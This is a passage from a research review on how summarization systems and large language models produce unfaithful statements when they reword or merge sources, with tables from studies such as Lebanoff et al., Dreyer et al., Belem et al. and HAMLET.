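Merging two sentences can introduce errors that copying avoids, because the writer has to decide which name goes with which verb. Lebanoff and colleagues published the first detailed human evaluation of merged sentences in 2019. They ran five summarizers from 2017 and 2018 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and took 500 summary sentences that appeared to merge two sentences from the article. They added 100 merged sentences from human-written summaries. On average, four crowd workers judged each sentence.

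The workers judged 61.7% of the machine-made sentences faithful, compared with 88.4% of the human ones. The 61.7% is the mean of five systems' rates, but one system contributed only 16 sentences. Counting every sentence equally gives about 57%. The most faithful system, at 76.9%, made only 6% of its sentences by merging and copied 30% outright. The least faithful, at 47.0%, merged most often, in 24% of its sentences.

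Faithfulness also depended on how a summarizer combined the sentences:

| Method | How the sentence is built | Faithful | Highlighted source sentences cover the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced concatenation | Two parts of similar length, one from each sentence, side by side | 82.6% | 94.4% |
| Unbalanced concatenation | The same, but with one part longer than the other | 69.4% | 84.6% |
| Entity replacement | A description from one sentence replaces a pronoun or description in the other | 53.1% | 77.6% |
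| Other | Any other way of merging | 25.2% | 27.0% |

The sentence "In 200 adults, pain fell by 30%, and in 80 children, pain did not change" is a balanced concatenation. It keeps each result next to its own patients, as a quotation would, but about one in six such sentences in the study was unfaithful. Summarizers made errors more often the more they took the original sentences apart.

The last row of the table is the least reliable. A program had used shared words to guess which two article sentences each summary sentence came from, and highlighted them for the workers. For the "other" sentences, the highlighted text covered the content only 27.0% of the time. Many of these sentences may have been entirely made up, but some may have drawn correctly on a part of the article that the workers overlooked. Lebanoff and colleagues acknowledge that wrong highlights could have biased the judgments,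 and report that agreement among the workers was rather poor.

The study gives no error rate for sentences that the same systems made from one source sentence, so it can't show directly that merging caused the errors. The closest comparison is with two other studies of summarizers from those years. One found 25% of outputs unfaithful, and the other found errors in 27% of summaries. The share of merged sentences with errors was higher, at 38.3%, even though a single sentence has fewer places for an error than a whole summary. These results concern systems that predate large language models, one news dataset, and merging within one article.

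Assistants still make this kind of error when they combine articles. In the 2025 news study, evaluators at the Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles published at different times into one misleading story. Copilot told a Dutch evaluator that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on April 21, 2025. When another evaluator asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Copilot also mentioned his resignation as a presidential adviser, as if the salute had led to it.

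The journalists also found large differences between questions. Excluding sourcing problems, they saw significant issues in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll and 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A changing death toll requires an assistant to reconcile several reports, while one article is enough to answer the World Cup question. But a changing story also leaves more outdated articles for an assistant to find, so merging may account for only part of the gap.

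### Recognizing that two phrases name the same thing

To merge two sentences correctly, a writer has to know where they overlap. In the test data of *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments*, where people summarized several documents, each merged sentence draws on 2.7 source propositions on average, and these form about 1.6 groups with similar content. Much of merging is therefore recognizing that differently worded passages describe the same thing.

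*Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues, 2020) calls these overlaps "points of correspondence". In one of its examples, a news story reports the death of "Bahamian R&B singer Johnny Kemp" and then adds that "the singer" is believed to have drowned. To write that Kemp is believed to have drowned, a summarizer must know that both phrases refer to the same man. Pronouns, repeated words and plain nouns can connect sentences too, as can verbs for the same event, such as "died" and "drowned".

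Summarizers of the time often took a person and an action from an article but connected them incorrectly. One article reported that the actor Robert Downey Jr. walked out of an interview after a journalist asked about his politics and his past addiction. A summarizer wrote that Downey "started asking personal questions about the actor's political beliefs". Another article reported that the reality television star Kim Richards had refused to leave a place and was later accused of kicking a police officer. In the summary, the officer refused to leave.

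Shared wording is a poor guide to whether phrases in two sentences refer to the same thing. Annotators marked the matching phrases in 1,599 pairs of sentences from news articles, and only 38% of the matches had a word in common. Phrases can also share a word but refer to different people, like "200 adults" and "400 adults" in the painkiller reports. Three standard programs for finding phrases that refer to the same thing found only 20% to 26% of the matches, and 2% to 3% of those between verbs describing one event. These were 2020 tools, and the figures don't apply to current language models.

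If models merge sentences badly because they miss correspondences, pointing these out should help. Lebanoff, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization*, tried this with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. In one version, they made part of the network treat corresponding phrases as a unit. Five people then judged whether each of 200 merged sentences per system was true to its two source sentences and added no new meaning.

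The judges answered positively 71.7% of the time for the ordinary transformer and 70.9% for the version with marked correspondences. A difference this small could easily be chance, so marking the phrases did not make the sentences measurably more truthful. The paper nevertheless concludes that modeling correspondences is crucial. Poor training data is one reason to be cautious about the negative result. The correspondences in it were marked by a program that had found only about a fifth of the correspondences in the earlier test.

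In one example, the source sentences say that the International Criminal Court had opened an examination that could lead to war crimes investigations against Israelis, and that Israel and the United States had opposed the Palestinians' efforts to join the court. The ordinary transformer wrote that Israel and the United States were "investigating possible war crimes". The version with marked correspondences wrote that they opposed the court's investigation, which is closer, but in the source they opposed Palestinian membership.

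The same judges rated human-written fusions truthful only 67.2% of the time, less often than either transformer's. The human sentences copied less, with only 21% of their three-word sequences occurring in the source sentences, against 54% for the ordinary transformer. Some human sentences contained information that the two source sentences lacked, perhaps because their writers had summarized the whole article. But Lebanoff and colleagues also suspect that people see less extractive sentences as less truthful. If so, human judgments are biased toward copied wording, much as some automatic detectors are.

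This bias could explain some of the difference between simple concatenation and more complex merging in the 2019 study. It can't easily explain the difference between people and machines, because the workers judged the human-written sentences more faithful than any system's.

### Invented names and misplaced ones

Entity hallucination covers two different mistakes: binding errors, in which the model confuses one entity in the source with another, and inventions, in which it adds an entity the source doesn't mention, such as a fourth painkiller trial in 600 adults. A model can invent a name while summarizing a single sentence, but it can confuse names only when there are at least two.

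Early annotation studies divided errors somewhat differently. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues separated intrinsic from extrinsic errors. A year later, FRANK used a finer list that includes wrong entities, wrong relations, wrong circumstances such as time or place, and faulty coreference. Citing FRANK and another 2021 study, *Extractive is not Faithful* reports that wrong entities and wrong predicates (what a sentence says that someone did or was) were the most frequent problem in abstractive summaries.

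Large language models make most of their errors by mishandling the source. For *HALOGEN*, Ravichander and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, and annotated by hand 100 hallucinated statements from the better performers' summaries. Of these, 83% were intrinsic errors, which misrepresent the article, and 17% were additions from outside it. Wrong entities and wrong predicates were again common, while grammatical errors had become rare.

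One weak model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of the 17 additions. When Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 more of its errors, 46% were additions. More capable models seem to have mostly stopped adding outside facts to summaries, so their remaining errors seem to be mainly confusions of facts already in the source. The 83% is a share of the errors, not of all statements, and an automatic checker flagged only 3% of the statements in GPT-4's summaries. The intrinsic group also includes errors unrelated to merging, such as a wrong verb for the right person.

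The same benchmark includes a task of making a text easier to read, which mainly requires rewording. Ravichander and colleagues annotated 100 hallucinated statements from this task too. About half inserted new information and about half replaced one fact with another, so additions made up a much larger share of the errors than in summaries. The two tasks used different texts and error categories, but the contrast fits the idea that models make different kinds of errors when they reword than when they merge.

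Binding errors can be hard to spot in long texts. In *FABLES* (2024), people checked claims from language models' summaries of whole books. Of 205 unfaithful claims, 38.6% misstated the condition of a character or a relationship, and 31.5% misstated an event. For about half of the claims, readers could not point to a passage that refuted them and had to reason indirectly from the story. An invented character would be easier to catch, since a search for the name would find nothing.

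*SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for locating hallucinations within a text, separates the two mistakes more clearly. It sorts errors that automatic detectors missed, so the mix may be different among all the errors that models make. An "unsupported detail" is a specific fact that the source doesn't contain. "Misattribution" covers content that is related to the evidence but in the wrong place, as when a response merges information from separate cases or applies facts about one entity to another. "Side effects were rare" is an unsupported detail, and "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30%" is a misattribution.

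## Experiments that vary how far the wording departs from the source

Summaries that copy more tend to contain fewer errors, but they often come from different systems, trained on different data, than summaries that copy less. Testing whether rewording itself causes errors requires changing how much a model copies while keeping everything else the same. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) came close to this by penalizing BART, a transformer that predates today's large language models, for copying as it generated summaries.

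### A penalty on copied phrases

The experiment needed a measure of how far a summary's wording departs from its source. Dreyer and colleagues built one called MINT out of five measures of overlap. The first four, *p*₁ to *p*₄, are the shares of the summary's single words and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the source. The fifth, *r*, is the length of the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the summary. It catches copying with small changes, such as a sentence from a court report with "verdict" changed to "decision". MINT is one minus the harmonic mean of the five:

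MINT = 1 − 5 / (1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂ + 1/*p*₃ + 1/*p*₄ + 1/*r*)

An exact copy scores 0%, and a summary that shares almost no wording with its source scores close to 100%.

MINT measures rewording but not merging, as the painkiller example shows. Every sequence of up to four words in the false sentence "In 400 adults, pain fell by 30%" occurs in the report of trial A or trial C. Six of its seven words also appear in the same order when the three reports are read one after another, so *r* is 6/7 and MINT is only about 3%. The correct paraphrase "Pain dropped by 30% among 200 adults" shares no three-word sequence with the reports, so it scores 100% before Dreyer and colleagues' correction for zero counts.

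BART writes a summary by searching for a likely sequence of words. Dreyer and colleagues multiplied the probability of each candidate by a discount for every fragment it copied from the source. For a fragment of *l* words, the discount is

λ = 2^(−*l*²/*h*²)

The setting *h* is the length at which a copied fragment halves the probability. A four-word fragment has a discount of 0.5 at *h* = 4 and 0.0625 at *h* = 2, so a smaller *h* discourages copying more. Because the length is squared, one long fragment lowers the probability more than several short ones of the same total length. At *h* = 4, two separate two-word fragments leave about 71% of the probability, while one four-word fragment leaves 50%. Dividing by the discount instead of multiplying by it rewards copying.

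Dreyer and colleagues trained BART separately on three news datasets and ran each model at several settings, which produced 17 sets of summaries. They took 600 summaries from each set and picked one sentence at random from each summary. Three crowd workers compared each sentence with the nine most similar sentences in the source. Dreyer and colleagues call the result "factuality", but they mean agreement with the input, which is faithfulness. The table gives the share of sentences judged faithful, with MINT in brackets.

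| Training data | Copying rewarded (*h* = 2) | No constraint | Mild penalty (*h* = 4) | Strong penalty (*h* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 94.8% (9.7) | 91.2% (17.6) | 87.0% (43.5) | 76.7% (70.8) |
| Multi-News, first 800 words | 82.2% (26.8) | 73.5% (37.0) | 68.5% (56.1) | 53.5% (76.2) |
| Multi-News, first 500 words | 73.5% (33.6) | 66.5% (45.9) | 59.7% (62.3) | 46.5% (79.7) |
| XSum | 51.7% (74.5) | 45.3% (80.8) | 43.7% (84.0) | 40.7% (88.3) |

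In all four rows, faithfulness fell with each step toward freer wording. One article reported that a panda cub at the National Zoo in Washington had made its debut in a five-minute live stream. Two summaries, with MINT scores of 46% and 67%, got this right. A third, with a score of 80%, wrongly described the debut as a birth that lasted five minutes.

Within a row, the trained model and the articles stay the same and only the rule for choosing words changes, so the penalty must have caused the drop. Rewarding copying also interferes with the model's word choice, yet it made the summaries more faithful in every row. This is evidence against the possibility that the penalty caused errors just by steering the model away from its most likely words, rather than by making it reword. The mild penalty also did not generally make the writing worse. In a separate comparison of informativeness and coherence,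 people preferred the penalized summaries for CNN/Daily Mail and the ordinary ones for XSum, with mixed results for Multi-News.

A more serious problem is that a model can avoid long copied fragments either by rewording a sentence or by merging, which means jumping from one source sentence to another. The penalty may have increased both, and MINT doesn't measure them separately.

The penalty reduced faithfulness more on Multi-News, where each summary covers a group of articles on the same event. From one end of the first row to the other, faithfulness fell by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in MINT, compared with about 6 points in the two Multi-News rows. The number of sources may not be the reason, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Each has its own model, trained on summaries written in a different style. For Multi-News, Dreyer and colleagues also cut each group of articles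 to a combined 800 or 500 words, but the human summaries used for training could still refer to the missing text, so the model learned to write things that were not in its input. The 500-word version was less faithful than the 800-word version at similar levels of MINT, although both used the same dataset.

XSum is further evidence that the number of sources alone does not explain faithfulness. Its summaries cover one article each, yet they were less faithful than those of Multi-News. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a line to each model's results and used it to estimate faithfulness at a MINT of 50%. The estimates were 84.4% for CNN/Daily Mail, 68.9% and 64.4% for the two versions of Multi-News, and 56.7% for XSum.

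### Better rewording or less of it

Systems that copy equally can also differ greatly in faithfulness. Dreyer and colleagues had people judge five summarizers on CNN/Daily Mail articles. BART and an older system, BottomUp, both had MINT scores of about 17%, but people judged 91.2% of BART's sentences faithful, compared with 67.3% of BottomUp's.

To compare systems that copy to different degrees, Dreyer and colleagues propose a combined score, (2*F* + *A*)/3, where *F* is faithfulness and *A* is abstractiveness, measured by MINT. A system can offset a one-point loss in faithfulness with a two-point gain in abstractiveness. The CNN/Daily Mail summaries written under the strong penalty score highest, at 74.7, although almost a quarter of their sentences are unfaithful. The weighting may suit someone who values fresh wording, but it is a poor guide for a reader who mainly wants accuracy.

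Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, suspected that some methods for making summaries more faithful worked only by making them copy more. To test this, they measured the share of each training summary's words that came from its source, sorted the examples into four groups by that share, and trained one BART model on each group. The four models copied to different degrees, and none used any special technique to improve faithfulness. Plotting their faithfulness against the amount they copied gives a trade-off curve. A method makes rewording more faithful only if its results lie above this curve, meaning that it is more faithful than an ordinary model that copies the same amount.

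One of the two datasets was Gigaword, where the model's task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. Three people judged each of 200 headlines per system.

| System | Words taken from the source | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the most abstractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Trained on the second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Trained on the third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
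| Trained on the most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% |

Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model finds hardest to predict. DAE ignores the parts of training summaries that an automatic checker considers unsupported. Both were three or four points more faithful than the model trained on all the data, but they also copied more. A straight line between the two most extractive models predicts that an ordinary model would be 87.8% faithful if it copied as much as Loss Truncation, and 87.5% if it copied as much as DAE. Both methods scored slightly below these figures. With 200 headlines, gaps this small could be chance, so the result is weak evidence of harm, but it shows no sign of improved rewording. On the second dataset, of how-to articles, DAE was more faithful than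 an ordinary model that copied as much, while Loss Truncation again was not.

Each Gigaword input is a single sentence, so the model has nothing to merge. Faithfulness still fell from 89.2% to 71.8% between the most extractive and the most abstractive model. Rewording alone may not explain the whole drop. The people who wrote the original headlines had the full article, so a model trained on the most abstractive headlines may also have learned to add facts that aren't in the source sentence, as with XSum.

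Ladhak and colleagues also found that the trade-off is not fixed. For each article, they used the human judgments to pick the most faithful of the four models' headlines, preferring freer wording among equals. The chosen headlines were 98.0% faithful, while only 63.6% of their words came from the source. The faithfulness score is somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of four judged headlines favors those that were judged too generously. A more realistic version replaced the human judgments with a retrained FactCC checker. The headlines it chose were 84.2% faithful, with 64.6% of their words from the source. They copied less than headlines from the model trained on all the data and were about as faithful. The models often produced good abstractive headlines, and the difficulty was in recognizing them.

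These experiments used a model from before the era of chatbots. Large language models show a similar pattern when a method moves their wording closer to the source instead of further from it. *BLooP* (2026) encouraged Llama to copy pairs of words from the source, which made its summaries more faithful and less original.

### Rewriting the same quotations

Worledge and colleagues studied the trade-off in GPT-4's answers to 480 questions, which included Google searches, medical questions and questions that required combining several Wikipedia passages. GPT-4 first wrote an answer made mostly of exact quotations. It then rewrote that answer in three ways, following instructions to rephrase it (the paraphrased level), make it more concise (the entailed level) or improve it by adding information (the abstractive level). All three versions start from the same quotations, so a difference in source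 material can't explain why one does worse than another.

Two further versions marked the ends of the scale. At one end, the answer was a list of passages from the sources, like a page of search results. At the other, GPT-4 answered without seeing any sources, and a Google tool called Vertex then looked for citations. Thirty-one crowd workers rated how useful the answers seemed and checked whether the citations supported each sentence.

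As answers became more abstractive, perceived usefulness rose by up to 200%, the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. The figures for usefulness and citation compare answers written without sources with the list of passages, and the figure for checking time compares them with the quoted answers. Much of the fall in citation quality therefore results from including answers written without sources. The design also explains part of the fall in the most abstractive rewrite, because GPT-4 had instructions to add information that the quotations did not contain.

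The versions in between are more informative about the effect of rewording. The shares in the table below are calculated from Worledge and colleagues' counts of the sentences that failed the check and the reasons they failed.

| Version | Not fully supported by its citations | Citations support only part of the sentence | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 9.7% | 2.5% | 1.19 |
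| Rephrased | 11.3% | 6.6% | 1.33 |
| Made concise | 14.8% | 9.9% | 1.90 |
| Information added | 23.8% | 12.4% | 1.75 |
| Written without sources | 56.5% | 11.6% | 3.14 |

The total hardly changed between the quoted and rephrased answers, but the reasons for failure did. About two thirds of the failures among quoted sentences had no citation at all, which a reader can see at a glance. In the rephrased and concise versions, most failures were sentences whose citations supported only part of the sentence. Such sentences were about four times as common in the concise rewrite as in the quotations, although GPT-4 had no instruction to add anything at either step.

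Rephrasing is the closest this study comes to testing wording alone, since it barely raises the number of citations per sentence. Making the answer concise raises that number from 1.33 to 1.90, which suggests that it also merges more material, so the additional failures could come from either the wording or the merging. The citation method also changed, because a program matched the quotations to their sources, while GPT-4 chose the citations for the rewrites. Some of the partly supported sentences may therefore be faithful to a quotation that GPT-4 did not cite.

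The rewrites did have advantages. One question asked whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer listed four statements and left the reader to work out the answer. The concise version began with "No" and explained that one director was Argentine and the other British. On questions of this type, about half of the quoted answers that readers found less than fully useful gave the facts without the conclusion. Concise answers also averaged 33 words, compared with 57. But readers needed over 40% more time to check a rephrased sentence than a quoted one, even though rephrasing did not shorten the answers.

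### Themes and details

"Abstract" can also describe a statement's content. "The trials disagreed" is more abstract in this sense than "Trial C had 400 adults", however each is worded. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models are less faithful about themes than about details. Its benchmark, HAMLET, uses 16 recent novels averaging about 101,000 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4o divided the content of each 4,000-token section into central themes, supporting ideas and specific facts. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, then read a whole novel and wrote short summaries in answer to questions about particular sections.

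For questions about meaning, the share of faithful sentences was almost the same at each level of abstraction: 57.5% for themes, 57.1% for supporting ideas and 59.0% for details. For questions about the plot, the share rose from 50.1% for themes to 59.7% for details. Deng and colleagues conclude that hallucination does not depend on the level of abstraction, which fits the results for meaning better than those for the plot. Even for the plot, though, faithfulness varied much less between levels than coverage did. For questions about meaning, the models included 76% to 90% of the themes but only 11% to 27% of the details.

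This does not contradict Dreyer and colleagues, because HAMLET varies the level of the content but does not control the wording. A model can copy a theme that the narrator states outright, or describe a small detail in entirely new words. If models reword themes and details about equally, sentences about each could be equally faithful even though rewording causes errors.

The low overall rates partly reflect how HAMLET checks the summaries. GPT-4o compares each sentence with only the section that the question came from, so a sentence supported only by another chapter can count as unfaithful. This probably most affected sentences that matched none of the listed facts, only 27.4% of which passed on questions about the plot.

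### Reasoning models

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with mathematics and programming. Tests on models released up to 2025 give mixed results on whether this also helps with summaries. It might help because the model has a chance to check its claims against the source.

The clearest comparisons are between a reasoning model and a closely related model that answers directly. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations, from short chats to long meetings. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split each summary into small facts and checked them against the conversation.

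| Model | Faithful facts, without reasoning | Faithful facts, with reasoning | Key facts included, without reasoning | Key facts included, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 95.3% | 93.9% | 59.8% | 68.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.2% | 93.8% | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.9% | 92.6% | 50.9% | 56.8% |

Reasoning made the summaries more complete but not more faithful. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored less than a point below DeepSeek-V3 on faithfulness, and GPT-5 matched GPT-4o. Faithfulness fell most for Qwen3-235B, whose share of unsupported facts rose from 4.7% to 6.1%, an increase of 1.4 percentage points, or nearly a third. The checker had a balanced accuracy of 87.1% against human labels, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

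In HAMLET, Deng and colleagues got a different result when they compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The reasoning version scored 12.8 points higher on faithfulness but 6.9 points lower on coverage of the key facts. None of the faithfulness gain was in sentences about details. In both studies, the version that covered more of the key facts was no more faithful, and usually less so. Including more facts gives a model more chances to make mistakes, but longer summaries don't automatically score worse, because both studies measure errors as a share of what the model wrote. The additional facts may be harder to summarize faithfully.

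Giving a model more time to reason does not reliably make it more faithful. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, raised GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high on how-to articles, scientific papers and tables. As the setting rose, its AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement with the source, fell, and its score on SummaC, the entailment method from Laban and colleagues, fell less. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no steady trend. On scientific papers, its AlignScore went from 0.88 without reasoning to 0.98 with a small reasoning budget and 0.75 with a larger one, while SummaC was highest with the larger budget. Neither measure is strong evidence about the effect of reasoning when the two move in opposite directions.

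Public rankings also disagree about reasoning models. Vectara reports hallucination rates above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 on its current test. The leaderboard in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) ranks reasoning models near the top, with rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for a later version of DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o. The two leaderboards use different tasks and judges, and the models on each differ in much more than reasoning.

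Yuan and Zhang also asked people to rate summaries for faithfulness on a five-point scale. GPT-5 scored 4.42, the highest of the five systems tested. GPT-4.1 scored lowest, at 3.98, when it first extracted important sentences and then wrote a summary guided by them. An automatic judge gave every system between 4.96 and 4.99, and rated the one that people ranked last slightly above the others.

Some elaborate prompts caused mistakes that a plain request for a summary avoided. A how-to article on cutting vegetables into thin sticks recommends making them two to three inches long for cooking and says that raw ones can be longer. GPT-4.1 kept this distinction when it was just asked to summarize the article. When it summarized the article in pieces and used those summaries to plan the final one, it gave two to three inches as the length for all the sticks.

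GPT-5's advantage may come simply from rewording its sources less, as Ladhak and colleagues found for Loss Truncation, rather than from careful reasoning. Yuan and Zhang found that the reasoning models they tested, o1, o3 and GPT-5, stayed relatively close to the wording of their sources. Across different ways of prompting GPT-4.1, the more abstractive summaries also tended to score lower on SummaC. Testing this explanation would require a trade-off curve for current models, so that GPT-5 could be compared with a model that copies just as much but doesn't reason.

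## Experiments that vary the number of sources

If merging sources causes mistakes, a model should make more errors when it has more documents to merge. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B. Each model summarized sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 documents, which were either news articles or conversations such as doctor's appointments.

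The documents came from SummHay, a benchmark whose creators had GPT-4o write them around a list of facts. Belem and colleagues therefore knew which facts, which they call "insights", each document contained. One insight is that Foot Locker had sales of $2.33 billion in the last quarter of 2022. Each insight recurs in at least six documents on the same topic, and none contradicts another.

The models had to list what the documents said about a given subtopic as bullet points. GPT-4o mini then compared the bullets with the reference insights, meaning the known facts about that subtopic in that set. Belem and colleagues calculated two scores for each summary and averaged them over 500 sets:

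recall = reference insights that the bullets cover / all reference insights

false discovery rate = bullets that match no reference insight / all bullets

The false discovery rate, also called the hallucination rate, reached 45% for news and 75% for conversations. As the number of documents rose from 2 to 10, recall fell clearly, but the false discovery rate changed by only about 5 points for most models. The largest increase, for Gemini 1.5 Flash, was under 10 points.

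The share of bad bullets hardly changed, even though two trials with one result each allow 2 false pairings and ten such trials allow 90. This doesn't fit a simple account in which every extra source adds errors.

### What the false discovery rate counts

Suppose someone asks what the painkiller trials found in adults, so the reference insights are the results of trials A and C. A model generates four bullets: "Pain fell by 30% in 200 adults", "Pain did not change in 80 children", "Three trials tested the drug" and "The results varied". Only the first matches a reference insight, so recall is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 3/4. All four bullets are faithful to the reports, but the second is about children and the last two are too general to match either result.

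Belem and colleagues read more than 700 bullets from summaries of two documents. In the news summaries, distortions of a document made up 9% to 37% of the errors, depending on the model and the instructions, and fabrications made up 0% to 9%. Most of the other errors were generic, redundant or off-topic bullets. They also found bullets that the automatic judge had wrongly rejected, usually because the model had merged two ideas into one, so the score counts some correct fusions as errors.

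Because so few of the errors are unfaithful statements, a real change in faithfulness could easily go unnoticed. If 30% of bullets count as errors and a fifth of those distort a document, then distortions make up 6% of all bullets. If distortions rose by half, to 9%, the overall error rate would rise by only 3 points, to 33%.

The rate also depends on how many facts there are to find. If each reference insight matches at most one bullet, then for a summary with *p* bullets and *r* reference insights

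false discovery rate = 1 − recall × *r* / *p*

The news sets averaged 5.2 reference insights with two documents and 9.2 with ten. A model that always wrote eight bullets and recalled 80% of the insights with two documents but 45% with ten would have a false discovery rate of 48% in both cases. The flat rate is therefore compatible with a model that does much worse on larger sets.

The same formula helps explain the high rates for conversations. Pairs of conversations had only two reference insights, so a list of five bullets would have a rate of at least 60% even if it included both. GPT-4o's rate on conversations fell from 71% with two documents to 56% with ten. Most of this fall came between two and three documents, where the number of reference insights rose from 2.0 to 3.6. The rate probably fell because there were more insights to match, rather than because GPT-4o became more faithful.

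### Finding what two documents share

In a second version of the task, the models had to give only facts that at least two of the documents mentioned. Here, "Pain did not change in 80 children" would be a wrong answer to a question about the painkiller, because only trial B found it. The documents and their number stayed the same, but the models now had to compare them.

Average false discovery rates rose by 10.5 points for news and 4.2 points for conversations, even though the models wrote shorter lists. Part of this increase comes from the scoring, because fewer facts now counted as correct. For two news articles, the average number of reference insights dropped from 5.2 to 2.6.

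The errors that Belem and colleagues identified by hand are better evidence. In the news summaries, more than 70% of these errors were bullets that broke the instructions, mostly by reporting a fact that only one of the documents contained. The models could usually report what was in a document, but they had trouble telling which facts appeared in more than one. A reader who trusted such a list would think that two sources supported a claim when only one did.

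### Topics that no document mentions

Belem and colleagues also asked about subtopics that were related to the documents but didn't appear in them. The prompt told the models to write "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary in about 79% of the conversation cases, and GPT-4o did so in up to 44% of cases. Llama 3.1 70B was the most reliable and declined 71% of the time on news.

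Here, though, models wrote more of these unwanted summaries as the sets grew, especially for conversations. The number of correct facts is always zero, so it can't distort this result. But larger sets are also longer and contain more material that resembles the missing topic.

Newer models still invent answers about missing subjects. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on documents that a program filled in from a database. Some questions were about people or things that no document mentioned, or details that a document left out. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model, GLM 4.5, invented answers to 1.2% of these questions, and the median model to about 25%. At 128,000 tokens, GLM 4.5's rate was 3.2%. Of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens, none stayed below 10%, and GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at the shortest length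 to 70%. Longer inputs again contained more documents, so either the length or the number of documents could be responsible.

### Starting from one document

Belem and colleagues didn't test any model on a single document, so their results can't show what changes when a model goes from one document to several. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, summarize one document and then repeat the task, adding one document each time.

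On scientific papers, where each "document" was a section of the same paper, faithfulness fell at first and then recovered, but on sets of news articles it rose steadily for most models. If merging articles caused errors, one would expect faithfulness to fall on the news sets.

This result is less clear than it looks because Wan and colleagues had MiniCheck read one document at a time. With more documents, this method accepts more unsupported sentences by mistake, but it may also reject more correct sentences that are supported only by two documents combined. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

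### More documents, same length

In most of these experiments, adding documents also lengthened the input and often the answer. Belem and colleagues' pairs of news articles averaged about 1,800 tokens, and their sets of ten averaged about 8,600. When a research agent searches more deeply, the number of documents, the length of the input and the length of the answer all increase.

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length of the input constant. Levy and colleagues used questions such as what the average summer temperature is in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics. Each question came with 20 Wikipedia passages. Two to four of these contained the information needed, and the rest were on related subjects. They removed the unhelpful passages in stages and lengthened the remaining ones with text from the same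 articles, keeping the useful passages in roughly the same positions.

The Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models scored about 5% to 10% better with fewer documents. Qwen2 showed almost no difference. The score measured how many words an answer shared with the correct one, so it doesn't show whether the wrong answers were unfaithful to the passages.

When the unhelpful passages came from random articles, the larger models did better with more documents. The similarity of the documents seems to cause more trouble than their number. This makes sense for the painkiller reports, because a model is more likely to confuse trial A with trial C than with an article about football. However, Levy and colleagues varied only the number of documents a model had to ignore, while the number of passages it had to merge for the answer stayed the same.

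*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models on tasks where the answer depends on every item, such as counting the positive reviews in a list. Each test contained between 2 and 2,000 items, all of which every model had handled correctly one at a time. GPT-5 gave the right total in 82% of tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 60%. Every model did noticeably worse above 200 items, and success rates fell below 20% at 2,000.

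Chen and colleagues added meaningless sentences to each item to separate the effect of the number of items from the effect of input length. The average item grew from 136 to 326 tokens, but the success rate for a given number of items barely changed. They ran this test only on cheaper and open-weight models, not on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The number of items clearly mattered more than length in these tasks, but the scoring exaggerates the effect of adding items. Only an exact total counted as correct, so one mistake could make the whole answer wrong. With the same 99.9% accuracy on each item, a model would judge 100 items without a mistake in 90% of tests, but 1,000 items in only 37%. Some failures did occur in the combining step, when a model labeled every item correctly but reported the wrong total.

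Roig's test also compares questions that need one document with questions that need several, on the same input. The cross-document questions involved counting, adding, comparing or following a chain of facts. The table gives the share of correct answers at 32,000 tokens.

| Model | One document needed | Several documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98.2% | 94.9% |
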